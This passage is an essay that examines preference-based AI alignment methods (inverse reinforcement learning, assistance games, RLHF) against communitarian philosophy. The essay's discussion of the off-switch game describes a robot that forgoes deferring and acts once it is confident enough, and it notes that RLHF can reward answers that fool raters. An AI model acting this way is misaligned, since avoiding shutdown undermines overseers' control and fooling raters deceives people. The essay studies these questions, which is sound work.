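# Communitarian objections to individual preferences as the basis of AI alignment

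## How machines infer what people want, and what this assumes

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act reliably in accordance with the values of the people they serve. Nobody knows how to write values into a program directly, so most researchers work with preferences, which are narrower and easier to measure. A person's preferences are the way she ranks the options in front of her. A system estimates this ranking from the choices she makes, or from her answers when she is asked to compare two options, and then acts to give her more of what she ranks highly. Communitarian philosophers and social theorists object that people acquire their values in communities and traditions, so individual preferences cannot serve as fixed inputs. How strong this objection is depends on what the methods assume, which is clearer from their mathematics than from general talk of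 "human values".

Designers infer preferences because people are bad at writing them down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example about a vacuum robot. Its designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt, which sounds reasonable, but the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

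### Preference, utility and reward

In the technical sense, a preference is only a ranking of options. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the two conditions that researchers usually impose on it. The ranking must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. When both conditions hold for a finite set of options, one can assign each option a number so that the option she prefers always has the higher number.

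Economists call that number utility. In the modern theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, preference became the basic notion, and theorists constructed the utility function to reflect it. If an option has utility 3, the number represents its place in someone's ranking, including her ranking of gambles between options. It doesn't measure how much pleasure the option gives her or show why she ranked it there.

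Learning machines use a version of utility called reward. Utility can apply to a whole course of events, but a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system tries to maximize the sum over time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a sum of rewards for each moment cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the present moment records that someone made one. The designer can fix this by adding more history to the description, but has to know which history matters.

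### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behavior. This requires a model of how a person's reward function leads to her choices, because the same action is stronger evidence of what she wants if she chooses carefully than if she chooses carelessly.

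The most common model in alignment research is the Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist whose distribution it borrows:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here c is a choice, U(c) is its expected utility to the person, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the total over all the choices gives probabilities that sum to one. The number β measures how reliably she picks what she ranks higher. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the option she ranks highest.

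Suppose a woman's religious community keeps fast days, on which she can either skip lunch or eat it. Skipping is worth 1 to her, eating is worth 0, and β is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, she skips lunch with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. She eats on about one fast day in eight, although she ranks skipping lunch higher. If β were 5, she would eat on fewer than one fast day in a hundred.

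A machine that watches her does not have these numbers and has to work backward from her choices to estimate them. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: skipping lunch on a fast day is worth 1 more to her than eating, or 1 less. Under the first she skips with probability 0.88, and under the second with probability 0.12. After seeing her skip once, the machine should assign the first hypothesis a probability of 0.88. This rises to 0.98 after she skips on a second fast day and passes 0.99 after a third. Real systems apply the same logic to far more than two hypotheses, usually by describing situations through a set of features and looking for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

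This procedure cannot detect a constant added to every reward, because her choices stay the same. That ambiguity is harmless, and Zeng and colleagues show that fixing the reward of one reference option removes it, as the example did by setting eating at 0. The strength of her preference is harder to determine. If she skips on 88 fast days out of 100, the record determines only the product of β and the difference in value. A difference of 1 with β = 2 fits the record as well as a difference of 2 with β = 1.

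More radically, the record also fits a woman who values eating over skipping and reliably picks what she values less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. They argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd combinations, because flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner yields an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, and some degenerate explanations are simpler still.

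So a machine needs assumptions about how people choose that it cannot learn by observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that a designer could assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would rule out the perverse reading of the fasting woman while leaving room for her mistakes. That may well work in practice, but the assumption would still come from the designer rather than the data.

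### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning on its own has two flaws as a basis for a helpful machine. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this flaw as easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward. They consider the second flaw more serious. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she acted alone while the machine silently observed, but people who know that somebody is learning from them explain, demonstrate and correct.

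Their alternative, now called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the situation, what both of them do, and a parameter, θ, that stands for what this particular person cares about. The game starts with a single random draw of θ, which only the person sees. The machine starts with the probabilities of θ's possible values and updates them as it watches what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two can play optimally using only the current situation and the machine's current probabilities for θ.

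A simple example in the same paper shows why this changes behavior. A person can make two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and can then make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. But a robot that takes this choice at face value, with no prior idea of θ, concludes that she values paperclips much more than staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 of her own output to gain 3.2 from the robot's. The shared reward therefore gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither is specified as a goal.

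The shared reward also gives the machine a reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce a plan and let the person stop it. In the fasting woman's case, her household assistant could order lunch but does not know whether she is keeping today's fast. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to lunch being worth 1 to her and 0.3 to its being worth −1. Ordering at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the assistant announces the order and waits, she allows it when it is welcome and stops it when it is not, so the expected value is 0.7, which is 0.3 more than ordering at once.

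In general, if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good for her and some to it being bad. A machine that is certain about her reward gains nothing by waiting.

The result weakens when people sometimes decide incorrectly. If the woman answers the assistant with the noise of the first example, she is right 88 percent of the time. At the original odds, waiting is then worth 0.58 and still beats ordering. But if the machine is already 95 percent sure that she wants lunch, the expected value of ordering is 0.90 and that of waiting is 0.83, so it orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this behavior, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)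 similarly finds that with an imperfectly rational person, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. In all of this, the machine is uncertain only about the value of θ, so it can represent doubt about whether it has read her correctly but not about whether what she wants is worth wanting.

### Language models and larger games

A different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made inferred preferences commercially important. It begins with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing politely and giving a new date, the other suggests saying offhandedly that they were busy, and the annotator picks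 the first. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers from many such comparisons. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The resemblance to inverse reinforcement learning is close enough that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews language-model alignment as a whole from that angle. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, go further and learn an explicit reward from example answers alone, without comparisons. They train a small classifier to distinguish the examples from the model's own output using a handful of features.

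RLHF and assistance games give the person different roles. In RLHF she scores the model's answers, and any answer that earns a good score counts as a success, even if it fooled her. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so fooling her gains nothing. RLHF as companies usually practice it also rates one reply at a time, which gives a model little reason to ask what the user meant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes both points in favor of assistance games. The first point needs a qualification, because something has to compute the true reward during training. In the paper's sketch of how to apply the idea to chatbots, a second language model does this by judging whether the assistant has completed the task.

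For most of a decade, researchers studied assistance games only in small grid worlds with around ten possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where the person has in mind one of more than 10^400 possible houses and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, produced assistants that barely helped. The team's own algorithm, which learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions, produced an assistant that built about a quarter of the house and cut a simulated player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

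One of their side results bears on the Boltzmann rule. They needed a simulated player to train an assistant, so they tested how well several candidates predicted the recorded moves of real players. A player that approximated Boltzmann rationality did very poorly. Its cross entropy (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was about 12, compared with about 2 for models that imitated people. Training with a mixture of imitation and planning produced the best assistants. The recordings covered only five people and 18 sessions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

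Later work on language-model agents has moved in the same direction. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace the single fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink as a user talks, for example from "buy cake ingredients" to a vanilla cake for twelve without dairy. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action and asks only if that outweighs the bother to the user. On a household planning task with users simulated by language models, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, against 44 percent for an earlier system trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. In all of these systems, the assistant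 serves a single user and tries to learn what that user wants.

### What preferentism claims, and which parts are optional

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave a name to the outlook behind these methods. They call it preferentism, and they break it into four theses:

1. People's behavior is well described as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
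2. To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and researchers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with several people when it does the same for their preferences combined, usually as a weighted sum, for which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supplies the standard argument.

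In alignment research, a principal is a person whose preferences the machine should serve. The third thesis covers one principal and the fourth covers many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the four theses as a cluster of views and observe that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only the first when it is used strictly to explain behavior. The assistance game adds the second and third. RLHF adds the fourth in practice, because companies pool many annotators' comparisons into one reward model.

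Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that RLHF annotators mostly judge how well an answer meets a criterion they were given, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they would like as users. On this reading, the most widely used preference-based method already aligns models with standards and treats preferences as evidence about those standards. This weakens the claim that practice is entirely preferentist, though the reward model still compresses every such judgment into a single number.

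The standard assistance game requires a reward function for the principal. Because that function returns one number, it presupposes that she can rank everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to material security without political freedom. This person may have no ranking of the two options, not even a tie. The definition also fixes θ before the machine arrives and keeps it constant throughout. Ma and colleagues show that this restriction can be lifted, but they had to change the definition to do so.

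The mathematics does not require that people care only about themselves. The reward function in the 2016 definition depends on the entire state of the world, which can include whether the fasting woman's neighbors are keeping the fast with her or whether her congregation will still exist in twenty years, and θ can give these any weight. The philosopher Johanna Thoma likewise notes that expected utility theory does not restrict the specific content of a person's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. In practice, though, researchers often do aim at self-regarding preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain, and the stock examples of coffee, lunch and paperclips encourage this.

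The approach also doesn't require everyone to share the same values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, responds to the charge that alignment researchers plan to load one universal set of human values into a machine by saying he knows of nobody in the field who thinks such a set exists. Communitarians who object that these methods presuppose selfishness are therefore criticizing a common practice, not a requirement, and those who object that they presuppose a uniform humanity are misreading them. The serious objections are to the assumptions built into the definition, namely that values lie within one person, form a single scale, and already exist when the learning starts.

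The best evidence on how common these assumptions are across the field comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against questions drawn from philosophy and anthropology. They found no definition or description of values in 79 percent of the papers. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent worked from principles. They classed 53 percent as treating values as static, and found that 87 percent used some form of utility maximization.

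Smart and colleagues started from four influential "seed" papers, all about RLHF or language assistants, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Research on assistance games would enter the sample only if it cited one of these papers, so the percentages describe the literature around language-model training much better than they describe alignment theory in general.

The figures also differ a good deal in reliability, because two annotators scored each paper and did not always agree. Smart and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. On whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, kappa was 0.467 and the annotators agreed on about 86 percent of papers, so the 82 percent figure is fairly solid. On whether values are static or dynamic, kappa was 0.133 and they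 agreed about half the time, which makes the 53 percent figure shaky. Smart and colleagues write that most papers locate values in individuals rather than collectives, but kappa on this question, the one that matters most to a communitarian, was 0.028, which is close to chance. The definition of the assistance game, where one person holds θ, is therefore better evidence than this count that alignment research treats values as individual.

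## What communitarian critics claim, and how to test a method against it

Philosophers were debating whether values lie within individuals long before anyone tried to teach values to machines. The modern debate began with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, Rawls assumed that government's main task is to secure and fairly distribute the liberties and resources people need to lead freely chosen lives. Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer disputed this, and others, usually their critics, called them communitarians. But according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism*, Taylor and Walzer call themselves liberals, Sandel prefers "republican", and MacIntyre denies that he was ever a communitarian.

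Communitarian critics offer particular arguments, each against its own opponent, rather than an official doctrine that an alignment method could be tested against. The two arguments most directly relevant to preferences are in Taylor's essay *Atomism* and Sandel's book *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*. Both works are about rights and justice, not AI, so a critic who borrows their arguments has to show that they also work against alignment research.

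### Taylor on the society behind the individual

In *Atomism*, Taylor (1985) uses the term for seventeenth-century social contract theories and their descendants, which treat society as formed by individuals to serve mainly their own ends. He counts some forms of utilitarianism among these descendants. That brings the charge of atomism close to preferentism, which, in its fourth thesis, adds up individual preferences much as a utilitarian would. Taylor also concedes that almost nobody uses the term except the view's opponents, so the label can discredit a view without an argument.

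His main opponent was the libertarian Robert Nozick. On Nozick's view people simply have rights, and they have them whether or not they owe anything to the society they live in. Taylor tries to show that nobody can consistently assert the rights and treat the duty as optional. Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, reconstructs the argument in detail, and it comes down to four steps:

1. People have rights because they have certain capacities, such as thinking rationally and directing their own lives, that deserve respect. Nobody demands free speech for a stone.
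2. If these capacities deserve respect, it is good that people develop and use them.
3. People can develop them only in a certain kind of society, with institutions that protect choice, a culture that offers real alternatives, and places where citizens deliberate and decide together.
4. Anyone who asserts the rights therefore has an obligation to help sustain that kind of society.

The third step is a factual claim. Taylor regards the evidence for it as overwhelming, and it probably is. The second step is easier to resist, since a libertarian can say that respecting a capacity only means not interfering with it. Taylor thinks this position is inconsistent, because the libertarian praises a capacity but is indifferent to whether anyone will have it in fifty years.

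Will Kymlicka, a liberal philosopher whose reply Sadian reports, mostly questions whether liberals disagree with the argument. Nozick may have overlooked the social supports of freedom, but Rawls and Ronald Dworkin did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, noting that the third part of Rawls's book, which few readers reached, examines the psychological and social conditions in which people come to care about justice. Kymlicka adds that the argument gives no reason to favor any particular community's way of life. The fourth step protects whatever kind of society produces free individuals, and quite different societies might do so.

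A further problem is that someone could accept all four steps and still treat society as a tool, maintaining it only because he needs it. Taylor answers that people owe an unconditional debt to the culture that gave them their identity as free individuals. That may be true, but the four steps show only that free people need such a society.

How well Taylor's argument works against preferentism depends on why a designer wants a machine to serve preferences. If her reason is that people can reflect and choose for themselves, she has accepted the first step of his argument, and she should care whether the machine's help undermines the families, schools and congregations where people learn to reflect and choose. If she thinks instead that satisfying a preference is good whatever capacity lies behind it, the argument doesn't apply to her. She will have to explain why the fasting woman's preferences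 count and a thermostat's "preference" for 20 degrees does not, but she can answer without appealing to society, by saying that the woman has feelings and the thermostat has none. *Atomism* is therefore an argument against the many designers who appeal to autonomy, but it has little force against strict preferentists.

### Sandel on the chooser behind the choices

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel argued against Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their talents, social class or idea of a good life. Sandel worked out what sort of being could make such an agreement. Matravers and Pike reprint two long passages from the book in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2003).

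Sandel approaches the question through desert. Rawls held that nobody deserves her talents, or even the character that makes her work hard, because both depend heavily on luck. It seems to follow that nobody deserves what her talents earn. Nozick objected that a painter can deserve praise for a painting without deserving her gift, because the grounds of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". Sandel agrees with Nozick, and thinks Rawls can reply only by holding that the gift never belonged to the painter in any deep sense. On that view, her talents, character and convictions are "mine rather than me", in Sandel's phrase, meaning that she has them but is herself something distinct from them.

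He calls what remains the unencumbered self and describes its history as a series of subtractions. In a caste society, a person is inseparable from the rank of her birth. In a free market, rank no longer counts, but the advantages of class still decide how she fares. Under fair equality of opportunity, class no longer counts either, which leaves natural ability and effort. Rawls treats even these as accidents, so all that remains of the person is a bare capacity to own attributes and choose ends.

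One of Sandel's two complaints about this self is that it cannot really choose. It has no convictions of its own by which to judge its desires, so it can only take "pre-existing desires, undifferentiated as to worth" and find the best available means of satisfying them. Sandel meant this as an objection to Rawls, but it also describes the assistance game almost exactly, since the machine looks for the means of satisfying a person's wants whatever their worth.

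The other complaint is that the picture misdescribes moral experience. People understand themselves as members of a particular family or people and as citizens of a particular republic, and living by these loyalties is part of understanding who they are. A person may owe some people more than justice requires "or even permits" because of attachments that partly define her, even if she never agreed to anything. Sandel thinks someone incapable of such attachments would lack character and moral depth. He accepts that people can reflect on the history they inherit and gain some distance from it, though the distance is "always precarious and provisional".

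The political theorist Amy Gutmann is one of many who have defended Rawls. As Matravers and Pike summarize her reply, liberalism rests on the fact that modern societies contain people who disagree, and needs no theory of the self. She also argues that Sandel's position has an awkward consequence. If people take their identity partly from their community's values, then people raised in liberal democracies have liberal justice as part of who they are. The dispute is less active than it once was, but Barman and Panda (2025) still defend Rawls's conception of the person against Sandel in *Reassessing the Self*.

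Whoever is right about Rawls, the principal in an assistance game does not fit the idea of an unencumbered self well. Her θ is drawn at random and in the standard version she cannot change it, which makes her more encumbered than anybody Sandel describes. A subtler part of his criticism still applies, because the game treats her as the same player whatever the value of θ. It would count her as the same person whether the draw made her faith strong, weak or absent, whereas Sandel would say that some values of θ would make her a different person.

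Sandel's lecture *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (1997) deals more directly with preferences. It argues that from around the 1940s, American economic policymakers took consumer preferences as given and stopped asking what kind of citizens an economy produces. His best example is the price of razors. Louis Brandeis, a reforming lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, wanted to let manufacturers such as Gillette stop shops from selling below a fixed price. Razors would cost more, but small druggists and hardware stores would survive competition from the chains, and this would preserve a class of independent people able to govern their own towns. Thurman Arnold, who ran federal antitrust enforcement from 1938 to 1943, aimed instead to keep consumer prices down, and he won more cases than the Justice Department had brought in its entire earlier history.

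An AI shopping assistant that looks for the cheapest razor follows Arnold's position, probably without anyone having decided that it should. Sandel acknowledges a difficulty with Brandeis's position, which is that it gives government the job of shaping its citizens' character. Liberals see a danger of coercion in that, and the danger seems at least as worrying when an AI has the same job.

### Kymlicka's reply, and what it costs a preferentist

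Kymlicka concedes a surprising amount to communitarians. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view, things have worth for people only because their culture gives them significance, and people choose among ways of life within a framework that they did not choose. He also does not need the claim that a loyalty is better for having been chosen. Communitarians had undermined that claim by pointing out that hardly anyone chooses to love her parents, and that a marriage would not last long if the couple kept questioning whether to trust each other. On Kymlicka's account, liberalism requires only that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". A woman may live all her life by her tradition's firm ideas about what makes a good wife, but she must be able to question them.

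Communitarians answer that some attachments do not permit this. If a person could not set an attachment aside without serious and perhaps permanent psychological damage, it is exempt in practice, and one such case is enough to refute Kymlicka's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists candidates including a child's bond with her mother and an Inuit person's identity as an Inuit.

These examples are plausible, but how far they count against "no end is exempt" depends on how one reads it. It is probably false as a claim about psychology, but it survives as a claim about what others may forbid, because the freedom to re-examine an attachment takes nothing away from a person who cannot or will not use it. It also requires only that a person can question any given attachment, not all of them at once, and Sandel's precarious and provisional distance is enough for that. The two sides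 are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. The encyclopedia concludes that liberals were wrong to think they needed an ironclad theory of the self, and that communitarians were wrong to think that demolishing one would bring down liberal politics. It finds that the remaining difference is one of emphasis: communitarians hold that people have a vital interest in a decent communal life, and that the interest in choosing freely does not automatically win when the two conflict.

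Kymlicka's reply can't be used to defend the standard assistance game, because it relies on a person's power to revise her ends, which a fixed θ rules out. The language-model agents whose list of goals can grow and shrink as a user talks come closer to allowing such revision, although changing a cake order is a much smaller change than reconsidering a faith.

Kymlicka's view also differs from preferentism in a deeper way. *The Problem with Liberalism*, an article on how Kymlicka fits minority cultures into liberal theory, quotes him as saying that "our essential interest is leading a good life", which is different from getting whatever one currently ranks highest. The freedom to revise one's preferences deserves protection because people can be mistaken about what is good, and a strict preferentist has trouble even stating that idea. Kymlicka and the communitarians agree that people's present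 preferences don't settle what is good for them.

### Relational accounts that are about AI

Sabelo Mhlambi applies related ideas directly to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He draws on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. He argues that Western thought made rationality the mark of a person, that people have used this standard to deny others full personhood, and that the field of AI inherited it by trying to build rationality. If people become persons through their relationships, a system that erodes those relationships harms the people in them, even when it gives each person exactly what they asked for.

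Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, makes a similar case in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021). She objects to machine-learning systems that sort people and predict their behavior by treating patterns in past data as stable facts about them, because those patterns often reflect an unjust history. Under her relational ethics, designers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm, prioritize understanding why a pattern exists over predicting it, and keep revisiting what is fair.

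Much of this criticism concerns systems that classify people for somebody else's benefit, such as an employer's or a court's. In an assistance game, the machine works for the person it models, so objections about whom the system serves do not automatically apply. The critics' account of what a person is still applies, and Mhlambi's is stronger than Taylor's. Taylor argues that individuals need a society to develop certain capacities, while Mhlambi argues that being a person consists in relations with others. A reward function can assign value to the state of someone's friendships, but it still describes an individual valuing something outside herself, which is the view of a person that Mhlambi rejects.

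### Five claims

Between them, these critics make at least five different claims, and a method might meet some of these objections but not others. The woman from the earlier examples, whose religious community keeps fast days, can illustrate each claim.

1. Formation: people acquire their values from a community. She fasts because her parents and her congregation taught her to.
2. Shared goods: some goods exist only because people have them together. A fast that a whole congregation keeps is a different thing from forty people skipping lunch for forty private reasons.
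3. Constitution: some attachments make up the person, so no prior chooser stands behind them. She never looked over the available religions and picked one, and if she lost her faith she might say that she had become somebody else.
4. Standards: practices have standards that preferences answer to. She can be wrong about whether she is keeping the fast properly, however content she is with the way she does it. MacIntyre's account of practices and Taylor's of "strong evaluation" are the main sources for this claim.
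5. Obligation: some duties bind people without their consent. If her congregation needs someone to sit with the sick, Sandel would say that she may owe it her help, though she never signed anything.

The claims support one another less than they seem to. A gang can make up most of a young man's identity without his owing it anything, so the fact that a community shapes who someone is does not show that he has obligations to it. A chess player can agree that her tastes have no bearing on what counts as a good move and still feel free to give up the game, so a practice's standards do not establish an obligation either. Obligation needs a separate argument, and critics have pressed Sandel hard on this point. Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that when Sandel appeals to the obligations of membership, he risks undermining liberal principles on which he implicitly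 relies.

Taylor has warned against concluding that communities should come first because individuals depend on them. In a later essay, "Cross-Purposes", he separates questions of ontology (what one has to mention to explain social life) from questions of advocacy (what to support). As Sadian explains, Taylor thinks that either position on the first can go with either position on the second. A person can believe that human beings can't be understood apart from their society and still fiercely defend individual rights, or want her AI assistant to serve her alone. Taylor thinks that ontology helps to show which options are worth supporting, but choosing among them takes a separate moral argument.

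### Why formation is not enough

Of the five claims, formation is the easiest to establish, because almost everyone accepts that people learn their values from other people. It is also the weakest objection to basing alignment on individual preferences, since a preference with a social cause is still a preference.

A convert might come to the fasting woman's faith alone, at forty, by reading. If the two value the fast equally and choose with equal reliability, an assistant that watched them would reach the same estimate for both and help both in the same way. The Boltzmann rule has a term for how much a person values an option but none for how she came to value it, and the conditions of completeness and transitivity don't depend on that history either. A preferentist can therefore accept the whole story of the first woman's upbringing and change nothing. It is hard to see how a preferentist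 could do otherwise, because if a social origin disqualified a preference, hardly any would be left, and the preference for a more communal politics would be disqualified too.

To turn formation into an objection, a critic has to add a further claim. He might say that a particular upbringing worked through fear or falsehood, but then the fear or falsehood is the problem, and a delusion someone reached alone would be just as bad. He might say that formation never stops, so a θ fixed at the start later misdescribes the person. That is a serious criticism of the standard assistance game, but it is about change, and it would apply equally to someone whose values shifted for no social reason. Or he might follow Taylor and argue that whoever values the product of formation must also value its source, which brings back the question of why preferences deserve to be served at all.

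If communities form people's preferences, that may even make it easier for a machine to learn what people want. When the members of a congregation have learned to fast from the same teachers, evidence about one of them is also evidence about the others.

### Three questions for a method

Defenders and critics of preference-based alignment often misunderstand each other, because "the method can't handle communal values" may mean three different things. It helps to ask three questions about the method for each of the five claims.

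*Can the method represent the value?* A method passes this test if some setting of the reward function would rank outcomes as the value requires. The earlier promise example fails only until the designer adds the missing history. The test is easy to pass because, with a detailed enough description of the world and its past, a designer can write a reward function for almost any pattern of conduct by rewarding that conduct. So a defender who points out that θ *could* give weight to a congregation's survival is correct but has not shown very much.

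*Can it learn the value from data?* A designer can find out by looking for two people who differ in the value but would produce the same data. If such a pair exists, the designer cannot distinguish them with more data of the same kind, and needs either a new kind of evidence or an assumption. One such pair is the fasting woman and someone who chooses more carefully but has a weaker preference.

*Does the method establish which values deserve to be served?* The equations do not, since they take the principal and her θ as inputs. Preferentists answer that an AI should serve the principal's preferences because they are hers. This may be a good answer, but it is a moral position, and they have to argue for it like any other, because no record of anyone's choices could confirm it.

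The order of the questions matters because the remedies differ. A designer whose method fails on representation can enrich the model, and one whose method fails on learning can gather other evidence or defend an assumption. Neither remedy addresses the last question, which values to serve. Shared goods probably cause trouble mainly for representation, constitution for both representation and learning, and standards and obligation for the question of which values to serve. A communitarian who wants machines to follow a community's norms also has to answer all three questions, starting with which community they mean.

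A method can do well on the first question and fail on the last. For example, a man can spend each Saturday visiting his elderly father across town, which is worth 1 to him, or playing football, which is worth 2. With β = 2, he plays football on about 88 Saturdays out of 100. His assistant infers this preference, and he confirms it when asked. He doesn't feel torn, and he has no secret wish to be a better son. So the assistant books the pitch and sends his apologies to his father. The model can represent the visit's value as a number in the reward function, and could have represented a value of 3 just as easily. The assistant also learned the correct number.

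In East Asian societies influenced by Confucianism, however, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely held view that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents, which they may set aside only in the most exceptional circumstances. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore legally require children to support their parents financially. Someone who believes in this duty would say the assistant understood the man completely and helped him do wrong. A liberal might reply that he may spend his Saturdays as he likes, and the liberal may be right. But they disagree about what he owes his father, while the assistant was uncertain only about what he wants. If the designer changed the value of a visit from 1 to 3, the assistant would start planning Saturdays with the father, but the method gives the designer no way to decide whether to make that change.

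## Can the method learn values that a group shares?

One reply to the communitarian is that if people get their values from a community, a machine should learn from the community too. The assistant that booked the football pitch had learned from how one man spent his Saturdays. If it had observed a few hundred families in his town, it might have found that most sons visit their fathers. Inverse reinforcement learning needs no new mathematics for this, since the recorded choices can come from many people as easily as from one.

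### An experiment with onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, directly tested whether a machine could learn a culture's values as a child does, by watching. They chose altruism, meaning giving something up to help someone else. They recruited 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the team expected them to help more.

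The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs work in neighboring kitchens. Each chef has 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many soups as she can. Each soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The chef on the right has to walk much farther for onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but that takes time she could have spent on her own soup. Participants did not know that a computer program played the other chef. When the program had the right-hand kitchen, it signaled for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

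In the first round, everyone played on the easier side. White participants gave away 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants gave away 0.24. In the second round, everyone played on the harder side, where about half had a partner who shared onions and the rest had a partner who never did. When they returned to the easier side in the third round, those whose partner had shared with them shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before.

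The researchers trained one agent on each group's first-round play. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each of which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended on the bridge. A small neural network computed the reward of each situation from 18 hand-picked features, such as where the chef stood relative to the stove, whether an onion lay on the bridge and whether the other chef was holding one. Training started with a rough reward function and worked out how an agent maximizing it would play. It then compared how often that agent and the human players were in each situation, adjusted the rewards to narrow the gap, and repeated these steps. For comparison, the team also trained one agent only on traces that ended in sharing and another only on traces that did not.

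To compare the agents, the team divided the average reward along a sharing trace by the average reward along a cooking trace. This ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players, and both fell between the two extreme agents. Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot, the goal of the game, but the one learned from Latino players assigned more value to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion. Without further training, the agent trained on Latino players also had the higher ratio in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing quicker than cooking and some slower.

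### From onions to money

The new layouts were still kitchens, so the team also devised a task called "Keep or Donate". A richer agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer one with 2, and each loses 1 or 2 units at every step. Every 6 to 10 steps there is a payday, when the richer agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. Without gifts, the poorer agent soon runs out. At each step the richer agent either keeps its money or donates one unit.

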